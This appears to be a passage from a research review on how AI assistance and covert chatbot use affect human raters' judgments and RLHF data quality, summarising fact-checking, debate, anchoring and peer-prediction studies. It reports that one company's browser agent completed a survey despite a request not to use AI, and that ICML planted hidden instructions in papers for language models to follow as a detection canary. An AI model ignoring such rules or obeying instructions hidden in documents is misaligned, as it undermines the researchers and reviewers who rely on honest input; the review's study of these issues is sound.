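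The results on shared links suggest that the best arrangement depends on how many people judge each pair. A developer who pays for only one judgment might lose little by giving the rater links that someone else found. With five judgments, it would probably be better for each rater to search separately. The source of the links also matters. Resnick and colleagues took theirs from liberals, moderates and conservatives who had looked for evidence on both sides. Raters who rely on quotations chosen by the model under review don't have this protection against cherry-picking.

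## Does help from an AI tool improve the judgment or replace it?

To check where the Euro 2024 final took place, a rater without an AI tool has to choose search terms, pick a page and decide what it proves. An AI tool can do all of this in seconds, and the developer can choose how much of the result to show the rater, from a list of web pages to a finished verdict. If the tool is usually right, raters who use it will match the gold labels more often, whether they weigh its evidence or just copy its conclusion. If they just copy it, the developer could get the same labels from the tool without paying raters.

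Average accuracy can't show whether the tool is improving raters' judgment or replacing it, so researchers also look at the cases in which the tool is wrong. Raters who treat the tool as a source of information should do no worse on those cases than raters without it, while raters who defer to it will do much worse.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking tool

The most relevant experiments are by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, because their raters judged real AI output. The 1,918 sentences they judged came from answers that Google's chatbot gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. In a typical example, an answer about green lakes mentions phosphorus and nitrogen, and the rater must decide whether it is accurate to say that they fertilize algae. Three people specially trained in fact-checking judged each sentence, and their majority view served as the correct answer. The raters being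 tested came from Prolific, a website where researchers hire people for studies. The researchers had screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts.

Even the "unassisted" raters could search the web, so the experiments measure what an AI tool adds to open-book judging.

In the first wave, 475 people rated sentences without the tool. Their individual ratings matched the gold label 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote on each sentence matched it 80.6% of the time (84.7% according to an appendix to the paper). The tool, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on human demonstrations of fact-checking, was right 87.7% of the time on its own, so a developer who cared only about average accuracy would have done better to use the tool without the raters.

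### Sending people the doubtful cases

The researchers then looked for sentences on which people still had the advantage. They ran the tool 50 times on each sentence, discarded attempts that broke the required format, and took the most common verdict. The tool's confidence was the share of the remaining attempts that reached that verdict. For example, if the verdict was "accurate" in 30 of the 33 remaining attempts, the confidence was 91%.

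The tool's confidence was 62% or lower for 280 of the 1,918 sentences. The tool was right on only 60.5% of these, while the majority vote of unassisted raters was right on 71.3%. Routing by confidence means using the raters' vote for these doubtful sentences and the tool's verdicts for the rest. The tool was right on about 1,513 of the other 1,638 sentences, and the raters' vote was right on about 200 of the 280, so routing gets 1,713 of the 1,918 right, or 89.3%. This is a small but statistically significant improvement on the tool alone.

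Routing worked because people and the tool made different mistakes, and because the tool was wrong more often when its confidence was low. But by the same arithmetic, the tool made about 111 mistakes on the doubtful sentences and about 125 on the others, and no rater would see those 125 under this arrangement. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% cutoff using the sentences on which they report the result, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

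### Evidence, reasoning and verdicts

In the second wave, ten separate groups of about 72 people rated doubtful sentences. One group had no tool. The others saw different parts of its output (search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence), with warnings that it could be misleading. One group saw two long outputs side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not.

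| What raters saw | Accuracy on all 280 doubtful sentences | Accuracy when the tool's verdict was right | Accuracy when the tool's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the tool | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
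| Two opposed cases | 64.9% | no significant change | no significant change |

The paper gives the accuracy of raters without the tool as 69.3% in one place and 67.3% in another. The table uses 67.3% because it fits the breakdown by right and wrong verdicts. The 45% figure was calculated from the rest of its row.

Quoted evidence was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy, and it did no harm when the tool's verdict was wrong. This result is a little weaker than it looks, because the researchers compared nine forms of help with the baseline, which made it more likely that one would appear to work by chance. The statistical evidence that the tool's reasoning and verdicts can do harm is much stronger. Raters who saw them did very well when the tool was right but worse than chance when it was wrong.

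For example, if the tool confused the Euro 2024 final with Spain's semi-final, a rater who saw only the quotation "Spain beat France 2–1 in Munich" might notice that Spain's opponent in the final was England. A rater who saw the same quotation below a verdict and a fluent paragraph of explanation would have much less reason to read it closely.

The tool's verdict seems to have done less harm alone than with supporting information. When raters saw only the overall verdict, their accuracy dropped on sentences the tool got wrong, but the drop fell just short of statistical significance. When they also saw the tool's confidence score, the drop was significant, even though the score was always low on those sentences.

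The 64.0% figure is limited evidence because Jain and colleagues counted the tool as wrong when its final verdict was wrong, though the quotations behind that verdict may have been good. Raters could then use sound evidence even though the tool had misjudged it. If a tool collected one-sided quotations, as WebGPT's developers feared theirs might, hiding its verdict would not protect raters from them.

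Paying for accuracy didn't eliminate over-reliance either. In a further experiment, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. On sentences the tool got wrong, the bonus raised the accuracy of raters without the tool from 61.4% to 67.1%. But even with the bonus, raters who saw the tool's reasoning and verdicts did significantly worse on those sentences than raters without the tool.

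### What practice changed

The researchers ran the evidence version again with 264 people to collect enough ratings for a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences. Combining these votes with the tool's verdicts on the remaining sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for the same combination with unassisted raters.

The extra two points may come more from practice than from evidence. The unassisted votes came from the first wave, whereas people from earlier experiments could return for this one. In a third wave, the researchers used the same pool of raters and tested several versions at once. Unassisted individuals now matched the gold label 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%. On the doubtful sentences they were right 74.1% of the time, almost as often as the people who had seen evidence in the previous experiment (75.1%).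 Routing reached 90.3% with unassisted votes and 90.5% with votes from raters who saw evidence, so the evidence now added almost nothing.

Seeing the tool's verdicts lowered the accuracy of practiced raters, who had more skill to lose by deferring to the tool. Those who saw all of the tool's output, including its reasoning, verdicts and confidence, were right on 70.0% of the doubtful sentences, significantly below the 74.1% for those who saw none of it.

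A developer who hires new crowdworkers for every project may therefore gain from supplying evidence, while a steady team may search just as well on its own. Gemini 1.5 Pro is old by now, though, and a better model might find evidence that practiced raters miss.

### Explanations that persuade people of mistakes

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found a similar pattern with claims that people, not AI, had written from Wikipedia to fool each other. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Eighty crowdworkers, divided into five groups, judged 20 claims each.

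One group saw only the claim, as a closed-book baseline. Another also saw ten passages from Wikipedia. Software chose the passages, so this was closer to supplied evidence than to using a search engine, though the researchers describe the two as similar. The remaining groups saw explanations by GPT-3.5, which was given the same passages and whose verdicts were right 78% of the time.

| What people saw | Accuracy when GPT-3.5's verdict was right | Accuracy when GPT-3.5's verdict was wrong |
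|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| One explanation for each side | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were right 59% of the time with the claim alone, 73% with passages and 74% with explanations. With explanations, they needed about one minute per claim instead of two and a half, but they accepted nearly two-thirds of the model's mistakes.

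Adding the passages to the explanation did not reliably fix the problem. People who had both took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they had probably read the passages, but they were right only 43% of the time when the explanation was wrong. With only 16 people in each group, the comparison between 43% and 54% is uncertain, but it suggests that a developer who wants raters to think about evidence should remove the verdict instead of adding sources next to it.

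People who rejected a wrong explanation often did so because it contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 labeled as false the claim that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation placed his death in Osterville, Massachusetts, and his grave in the Bronx. About 41% of the correct judgments people made despite a wrong explanation relied on contradictions like this. A more capable model will probably contradict itself less often, which would make its remaining mistakes harder to catch this way.

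### When a verdict is worth showing

These results make it possible to estimate how reliable an AI tool must be before showing its verdict pays off. Let p be the share of cases in which the tool is right, a the accuracy of people when it is right, and b their accuracy when it is wrong. Their overall accuracy is then:

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × b

If p is the tool's accuracy, the figures from Si and colleagues give an accuracy of 0.79p + 0.54(1 − p) for people who read passages and 0.87p + 0.35(1 − p) for people who read the tool's explanations. Explanations are better than passages once p is above about 70%. But a developer could also use the tool's verdicts alone, which are more accurate than people who read its explanations once p is above about 73%.

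Showing people the explanation is therefore the best of the three choices only if the tool is right between 70% and 73% of the time. For the sentences in the Google DeepMind study, the range is about 74% to 76%. Below the range, showing people evidence without a verdict works better, and above it, they mostly make the judgments less accurate than the tool's own.

The calculation assumes that people's habits stay the same as the tool improves, which is probably not quite true. People who learn that a tool is nearly always right may defer to it more. Raters with real expertise would also have higher values of a and b. The samples are small, so the exact boundaries of the range are unreliable. But the range is narrow, which helps explain why people with access to an AI's verdict so often do worse than the AI alone.

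### Hearing both sides

The WebGPT and GopherCite papers proposed debate as a remedy for cherry-picked evidence, but Jain and colleagues found that showing raters a case for each side neither helped nor harmed them on doubtful sentences. They note that their model had not been trained to argue both sides, and that raters may have ignored the text, which was twice as long as in the next longest version.

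In the study by Si and colleagues, two-sided explanations raised readers' accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims that the single explanation got wrong. On the other claims, accuracy fell from 87% to 73%, because the model could also argue well for falsehoods. For example, when GPT-3.5 was asked to support the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, it wrote that he ranked third, but when asked to refute the claim, it correctly wrote that he ranked fifth. A reader with only those two paragraphs can't check which number is right.

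A larger experiment gave a more favorable result. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people four difficult questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Everyone could question GPT-3.5 at length but had no other sources. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answers were right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

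Those who read both arguments ended with 73% of their answers right, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not significant. Neither group beat the model's own accuracy of 75%. Those who read both arguments were, however, significantly more accurate on the questions the model had answered wrongly, with no matching loss on the rest. This finding is exploratory because the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance.

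Debate has since produced a clearer gain in one setting. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) examined whether debate can overcome people's prior beliefs. Its human judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate between AI models and 57.6% afterward. Their accuracy on related subtopics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that change was far from statistically significant.

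These judges' initial beliefs were wrong more often than not, so they had a lot of room to improve. The comparison is also with their earlier opinions, rather than with what they would have concluded from reading the evidence without the argument. Debate seems most promising when people are confident in a mistaken belief, and least useful when the tool's single answer would have been right.

Comparing two AI answers is already somewhat like this, since each answer may assert what the other denies. A tool could present the best evidence for Munich and for Berlin side by side. That would help if the quotations showed which match each report described, but a paragraph arguing for each city would do little to help a rater who doesn't follow soccer.

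### Researching an answer after seeing it

Raters normally see an AI's answer before they research the question, because they have to judge that answer. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues tested how seeing the answer first affects raters' research. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-choice questions each, on the same kinds of subject as before.

The freelancers first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read an answer by GPT-4, knowing that the model was usually but not always right, and gave a new estimate. Next they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without generative AI, and gave a final estimate. Half of them also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they might look into.

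GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. The freelancers ended up right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it. On average, their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later wave that offered $15 for every correct answer. The researchers think participants became surer of the conclusion whenever they confirmed any of the claims leading up to it, much as a rater might accept Munich after confirming that Spain won 2–1.

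Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Questions that mislead GPT-4 may also have misleading web pages about them, so people could become more confident in the wrong answer without seeing GPT-4's answer. Experts also thought only about 40% of the research questions on the list were likely to help.

Another ten people did the same research without seeing anything from GPT-4, and were right 73% of the time. The average is almost identical, but the individual scores were much more spread out. The two best, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while the two worst scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to settle anything, but this is the pattern one would expect if seeing the model's answer pulled both good and bad researchers toward the model's own level. A developer who can identify the best researchers might waste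 some of their ability by showing them an AI's verdict first.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 participants to answer six multiple-choice questions. The page already showed an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, and this first answer was right half the time. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, press a button for a Google search, or use any other website or AI tool. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

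After adjusting for other factors, participants had about eight times the odds of choosing the correct answer when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. The number of ordinary web pages they visited did not predict accuracy. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people anchored on the chatbot's answer and stopped searching as soon as one page agreed with it. But the browser extension recorded only page addresses, so the researchers couldn't see what people had read. They had also built the questions around misleading search results. For example, one question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The correct answer was a tigress, but a mosquito was a tempting wrong answer. Searching may help more with questions that weren't chosen this way.

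People who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, and the researchers propose consulting them as a better way to check. Their data give only limited support for that advice. The link between using more AI sources and accuracy was significant when the chatbot's first answer was right but not when it was wrong, which is when a check matters most. Individuals were also no more accurate on the questions for which they used more AI sources than usual. People who like to consult several AI tools may just be better at this kind of task.

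Whether participants checked an answer depended more on their habits than on the question. Eighty-two participants opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 opened them for none. A rule that merely permits research would therefore not change what many raters do. Participants who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot's answer was right and worse when it was wrong. Participants also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot used emojis and friendly phrases.

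### Suggested labels when there is no correct answer

Researchers can check whether a suggestion led people toward the right answer on a factual question. But a suggestion can also change labels that depend on interpretation or taste, and then no one can say that the new labels are wrong.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 people who labeled the themes in excerpts from community conversations. The main set contained 200 excerpts from New Yorkers talking about health and COVID-19 vaccines, with labels such as "Not wanting to get the virus" and "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labeled each excerpt. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 and could accept or ignore them.

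The suggestions did not save time. People averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without GPT-4's suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with them, though part of the difference came from an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful. People with suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. They failed simple tests of understanding about as often as everyone else, so they hadn't stopped paying attention.

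Their labels were still very different. Without suggestions, a majority of the five people chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When people saw the suggestions, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%. All five agreed on only 8% of the suggested labels when they worked unaided, but on 38% when the interface had already highlighted them. A developer who measures quality by agreement between raters would see this as a great improvement.

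When the researchers repeated the experiment with suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1, people's labels moved toward Llama's, which differed considerably from GPT-4's. If the suggestions had mainly helped people see what was in the excerpts, the choice of model should have mattered less. GPT-4 may still have noticed themes that people had missed.

The change affected what a reader would conclude from the data. In the unaided labels, "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal motive for getting vaccinated, with 4 cases. With GPT-4's suggestions, it had 19 cases and tied for second most common.

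Schroeder and colleagues then used the labels to test the models, as a developer might. They calculated F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine how many of a model's labels are correct with how many of the correct labels it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The model was the same in both tests, but its suggestions had changed the labels it was scored against.

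The task was labeling conversations, but the same danger applies to comparing AI answers. If raters see an AI judge's preference before choosing between two poems, their choices may reflect the judge's taste more than readers' taste. A reward model trained on those choices will learn the judge's taste, and the developer may take its high agreement with "human" data as proof that it has learned what people like. A rater who secretly asks a chatbot for its preference creates the same problem, except that the developer doesn't know which labels to distrust.

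### Help that informs and help that anchors

Later experiments generally support giving people sources to judge instead of conclusions to approve. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) showed people AI-generated answers, 70% of which were correct, along with the full document, the most relevant passages, or support written by a language model. Those with the model's support trusted the AI more and accepted more of its answers. Acceptance was correlated with trust in the AI but not with trust in the supporting material, so people don't seem to have accepted answers because they found the support convincing.

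People use sources when they are easy to reach. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 64% of the 208 participants opened both of the available evidence documents for every claim, and they rated evidence as more useful than anything else they were given. Participants still followed the AI's advice in 35.7% of the cases where it was wrong, though anchoring doesn't explain all of these errors, since some people would have made the same mistakes unaided. The rate was 39.5% among people who saw explanations of the AI's verdict and 32.1% among those who saw explanations of its uncertainty, so explaining the uncertainty may be safer.

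Showing people alternative answers may also help, without requiring them to read a debate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people a model's top two answers to 122 questions on which its confidence was low. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and did not change significantly when it was wrong. Showing evidence had roughly the same effect in the Google DeepMind study. But when the model was wrong, people still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time, so seeing two options reduced their reliance on the model's answer but did not eliminate it.

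Another common proposal is to have people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. It wasn't enough to prevent over-reliance in the experiments by Recchia and colleagues, where everyone gave an estimate first and most then moved toward the model's answer. Those participants knew little about the subjects and their first estimates were close to 50–50, so they had hardly any opinion to defend. Committing first may work better for a rater who has already done some research. It also gives the developer a record of what the rater thought before the tool influenced them.

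None of these experiments asked people to choose between two AI answers, which is the usual task in RLHF. The evidence suggests that a tool for that task should identify the claims on which the answers disagree, quote several independent sources and leave out its own verdict. For the Euro 2024 pair, it would show match reports that name the venue, without indicating which answer is better. It should not help raters judge style.

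Raters who see the same evidence can still make different mistakes. In the Google DeepMind study, people who saw the same quotations were individually right 75.1% of the time on the doubtful sentences, while their majority vote was right 84.5% of the time. Voting could have helped that much only if they often disagreed about what the quotations proved. Showing raters the same verdict is more likely to produce the kind of agreement that Schroeder and colleagues found among people who saw GPT-4's suggestions.

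## How often crowdworkers use language models covertly, and what that does to the data

A developer knows when it has shown raters an AI's suggestion, but it can only estimate how often they consult a chatbot without saying so. Most estimates come from written answers, because machine-written text is much easier to recognize than a choice copied from a chatbot.

### Machine-written summaries in 2023

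Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to condense a medical paper's abstract to about 100 words. They chose this task partly because it is tedious for people and easy for ChatGPT. They also had summaries that people had written of the same abstracts before ChatGPT existed.

The researchers trained a classifier on 128 of those older summaries, the 16 original abstracts and 320 summaries by ChatGPT. It classified about 99% of unseen summaries correctly. GPTZero, a general-purpose detector, had recognized only six of ten ChatGPT summaries. Of 46 new summaries, the researchers' classifier rated 21 (46%) as at least 50% likely to be machine-written and 15 (33%) as at least 98% likely. The widely quoted range of 33% to 46% comes from these two results.

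The web page also recorded what workers typed, copied and pasted, which gave the researchers an independent check on the classifier. Workers typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labeled all five as human. Pasting alone was weak evidence of language model use, because many people pasted pieces of the original abstract and rearranged them. But 13 pasted summaries shared little text with the abstract, and the classifier labeled 10 of those as machine-written.

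With only 46 summaries, even the cautious estimate of 33% has a margin of error from 20% to 45%. The task was also close to ideal for a chatbot, and the researchers said it was unclear whether their result would apply to tasks less suited to language models.

### Asking workers not to use AI, and making it harder

In July 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task on Prolific (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). They first gave 168 people no instructions about AI and estimated that about a third of them used it. They then divided another 720 people into nine groups, one for each combination of three kinds of request and three levels of difficulty. The table shows the estimated share of machine-written summaries in each group.

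| Request to workers | Ordinary text | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Use your own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Do not use ChatGPT or other AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Asking workers directly not to use language models reduced estimated use only slightly, but combining the request with either obstacle cut it by almost half. The obstacles are probably less effective now because chatbots can read screenshots.

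The machine-written summaries were good, keeping 40.1% of the keywords that carried essential information, compared with 31.2% for summaries classified as human. They were also more alike, scoring 45.6% on a measure of similarity, compared with 27.1% for the human ones. Telling people not to use AI had a drawback, because among the summaries classified as human, those by workers who had been asked directly kept fewer keywords.

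### Estimates from 2024 to 2026

Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed workers using language models. This is a share of researchers, so it can't show how much of the data was affected. Researchers who worried about covert use of language models may also have been more likely to take part.

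The 44 respondents who found suspected AI answers often relied on weak evidence. Twenty-eight mentioned a writing style that resembled AI, and 28 mentioned suspiciously fast work. Only five used automated detectors. Twenty-five excluded the suspected answers, but six kept them and treated them like any other answers. Nine of the 155 respondents also admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

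Workers' own reports of using language models vary widely. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) found that 34% of participants from a popular research platform said they had used language models to help with open-ended questions. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the question came up after a colleague of Xu's noticed survey replies that were unusually long, free of typos and suspiciously nice.

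A year later, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found far less use on Prolific and far more on Mechanical Turk. They ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy on both platforms and flagged participants who repeatedly pasted in outside text or admitted using AI, which came to 8% on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. These figures are rough because each group had only about 50 people. Also, 40.8% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together or been the same person.

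The best evidence on how much work is affected comes from chat histories. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) recruited 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and had donated their chat histories. They matched the histories to the workers' Prolific records, which covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. They used a language model to classify whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer, based on the conversations that took place during each task.

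Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on at least one study, it contributed to only 7,100 submissions, or 1.0% of the total. The rate showed no detectable increase over more than three years. Just 5% of the workers were responsible for 64% of the assisted submissions.

An estimate of 1% is compatible with the much higher estimates from 2023, because a worker may use a chatbot for a tedious summary but not for dozens of short questionnaires. The 1% could be too low, since about three-quarters of these workers also used other AI services more than once a month, and the researchers did not have those histories. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, since everyone in the sample used ChatGPT regularly. The estimate includes use that the study allowed, so not all of the use was covert.

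### Evidence about ratings and judgments

None of these studies measured covert use in comparisons of AI answers. Sehgal and colleagues came closest, because they recorded the kind of response that ChatGPT had helped with. About 53% of the assisted submissions, or roughly one in every 190 submissions overall, included help with a choice, a rating or an exact answer. In 55% of the assisted submissions, ChatGPT supplied content for a subjective or personal response, such as an attitude, a preference or an evaluation.

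Raters of AI answers may use chatbots more often than the average Prolific worker. In the same data, tasks that took longer or paid more were more likely to involve ChatGPT, and rating can take a long time, for example when comparing two long answers about tax law. But companies often train and supervise their raters, which may discourage chatbot use.

Academic peer review is another comparison, because reviewers also read and score other people's work. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized experiment at ICML, a large machine learning conference. Some reviewers were not allowed to use language models at all, while others could use them to understand papers and polish their writing but not to judge the work.

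In an anonymous survey afterward, 22.5% of respondents under the ban said they had used a language model anyway. The true rate could be quite different, because most reviewers did not answer the survey and the organizers had excluded those they had already caught. The conference had also hidden instructions in the papers for any language model to include two unusual phrases in its output. This method flagged only about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban, but it could detect only reviewers who uploaded the paper and kept both phrases in their review.

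The ban reduced AI use. Among reviewers randomly assigned to a policy, a detector classified 48% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35% under the looser policy. But on the 940 papers that had reviewers from both groups, the two groups' average scores differed by only 0.002 points on a six-point scale.

That is more reassuring about average scores than individual ones, because a model could raise some and lower others. Many reviewers also used models only to edit text they had written themselves, which needn't affect their judgment. A rater who has nothing to write and asks a chatbot for help is more likely to be asking for the judgment itself. Unlike most crowdworkers, reviewers are also experts in their field and have a professional interest in the outcome.

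### Why a click has no style

A 100-word summary contains hundreds of small choices about vocabulary, punctuation and order, and language models make many of them in recognizable ways. Detectors of machine-written text rely on these patterns. They don't work on ratings, because a rater comparing two answers submits only a letter or a number on a short scale, which looks the same whether the rater or a chatbot chose it.

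Researchers can't easily learn more from how the rater behaved. Xu and Malkin's method depended heavily on people pasting text into the survey, but a rater can choose "A" or "B" without pasting anything. The software could record a rater copying the two answers out of the page, but the rater could take a screenshot instead. Speed isn't a reliable clue either, since the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took longer on average than the others, though the difference was not statistically significant.

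Those people switched browser tabs more often. But tab switches were a poor guide to language model use even in a survey with nothing to look up, and they would be much worse under an open-book rule, because a rater who leaves the page to find the venue of the Euro 2024 final looks the same as one who leaves to ask ChatGPT.

Some developers, including the NVIDIA team, ask raters to explain each preference in a sentence or two, which a detector can check for signs of machine writing. A machine-written explanation wouldn't prove that a machine made the choice, because raters may decide for themselves and have a chatbot write the explanation. They could also let a chatbot choose and then explain the choice in their own words.

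Xu and Malkin's results show how hard it is to tell whether people who use AI for written answers also use it for multiple-choice ones. People suspected of using AI for their written answers differed significantly from the others on six of nine multiple-choice questions about their experiences and opinions, possibly because a model chose for them. But only 67% of them passed a simple reading check, compared with 91% of the others, and three leading chatbots answered the same check correctly. Many of them may therefore have used AI only to write and answered everything else carelessly themselves.

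Even over many judgments, a model can be hard to tell from a person. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) took groups of people who had labeled the same items, replaced each person in turn with a language model, and measured whether the group's level of agreement changed. For film ratings, the change was small enough to count as no difference. For judgments of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, they couldn't establish this, but that doesn't show that the model stood out. A model may be harder to detect in film ratings because people disagree so much about films that one more unusual opinion hardly affects the level of agreement.

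Software agents that control a web browser can complete an entire form, including questions answered by clicking. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested three of them on a version of their survey that included a request not to use AI. Google's and Anthropic's agents refused every time, while Perplexity's completed the survey in 7 of 30 attempts. Sehgal and colleagues cite an estimate that such agents make up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms.

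### Comparing a worker's choices with those of peers

A single choice does not reveal whether a worker used a language model, but 180 choices by the same worker form a pattern. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to use this pattern without knowing the correct answers. The method is a form of peer prediction, which scores workers by how well their answers predict those of other workers.

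Ordinary peer prediction fails when workers copy from the same chatbot, because their answers agree perfectly. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the developer collect a chatbot's answers to the same questions and measure whether two workers still agree more than expected after accounting for the chatbot's answers. If people share reactions that the chatbot doesn't have, two honest workers will sometimes depart from its choice on the same questions, which workers who merely copy it can't do.

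For a choice between two answers, the score is:

score = Σₖ P(Z = k) × [P(same choice on the same question | Z = k) − P(same choice on two different questions | Z = k)]

Here Z is the answer from the developer's chatbot, and k runs over the possible answers, A and B. The first probability in the brackets is how often the worker and a peer agree when they judge the same question. The second is how often the worker's choice on one question matches the peer's choice on another question where the chatbot gave the same answer. Subtracting the second removes the credit for agreeing by habit, so a worker who always picks A scores zero. When there are more than two options, the method counts two answers as agreeing if they occur together more often than they would by chance.

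Suppose, using invented figures, that the developer's chatbot picks A in 100 comparisons. Each honest worker picks A in 70 of these and B in 30. Any two honest workers both pick A in 60 and both pick B in 20. A different chatbot picks A in 90. The table covers only the part of the formula where Z = A.

| Worker and peer | Same choice, same question | Same choice, different questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
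| Two honest workers | 80% | 58% | 0.22 |
| Copier of the developer's chatbot, honest peer | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Worker who picks at random, honest peer | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Two copiers of the developer's chatbot | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Two copiers of the different chatbot | 100% | 82% | 0.18 |

Simple agreement would rank the copiers above the honest workers, while the new score gives zero to those who copy the developer's chatbot. But as the last row shows, two people who copy a chatbot that the developer didn't test score almost as high as honest workers, because they agree with each other where their chatbot differs from the developer's. If their chatbot had picked A in 80 comparisons instead of 90, they would have scored 0.32, which is higher than the honest workers' score.

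The method therefore depends on an assumption about which model people copy. After accounting for the developer's chatbot, honest workers' answers must still have more in common with each other than copiers' answers have with those of honest workers or other copiers. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption with five language models and found that it generally held when the developer and the copiers used the same model. A developer who doesn't know which model workers use can calculate the score with several models and keep each worker's lowest score.

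The method also treats workers as interchangeable and the questions as similar. Its guarantee under this assumption covers only simple cheating, in which a worker judges some questions honestly and copies or guesses the rest. It doesn't cover a rater who forms an opinion, asks a chatbot and sometimes changes their mind. To cover every strategy, the developer's chatbot would have to account for nearly everything that the copiers' answers have in common, and in the tests it usually didn't.

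### How well the method works

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on 10,461 comparisons of AI answers, the task that raters perform for RLHF. Two ordinary workers and two experts had judged each pair. Because nobody knew who had really cheated, the researchers replaced some workers with simulated ones. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% mostly gave the most common label in the dataset.

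They measured success as the chance that a randomly chosen real worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater, so guessing would score 50%. The new method averaged 85%, while the four alternatives averaged between 65% and 70%. In the worst tenth of trials, the new method scored 77% or less and the alternatives scored 45% or less, which means the alternatives ranked cheaters above real workers more often than not.

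The new method scored between 85% and 94% on three tasks that involved labeling hateful, offensive and toxic comments, only slightly better than the best alternative each time. In most cases, the developer needed the chatbot's answers to only half of the questions for the method to beat ordinary peer prediction.

Even at 85%, a cheater outranks a real worker about one time in seven. That makes the score useful for deciding whose work to inspect, but a poor reason to refuse someone's pay. The result also depends on simulated cheaters who copied every answer from GPT-4. Actual cheaters may consult several newer models, and only when they are stuck. Some of the "real" workers may also have used chatbots, and the researchers would have counted them as honest.

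The method has a more basic problem with questions of fact. If the chatbot correctly gives Berlin as the site of the Euro 2024 final, a rater who checked a match report and a rater who copied the chatbot give the same answer, and the method can't distinguish them. If unaided raters often share mistakes that the chatbot doesn't make, the method may even give raters credit for those mistakes as a sign of human effort. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend the method for subjective questions or tasks where human experts set the standard.

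### What copied choices do to the data

The harm to a reward model depends on how many labels raters copy from a chatbot. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, but a popular chatbot picks B. The table shows how the labels, and the reward gap they imply under the Bradley–Terry formula, change as more raters copy the chatbot.

| Share of labels copied | Share of labels favoring A | Reward for A minus reward for B |
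|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 1% | 59.4% | 0.38 |
| 10% | 54% | 0.16 |
| 20% | 48% | −0.08 |

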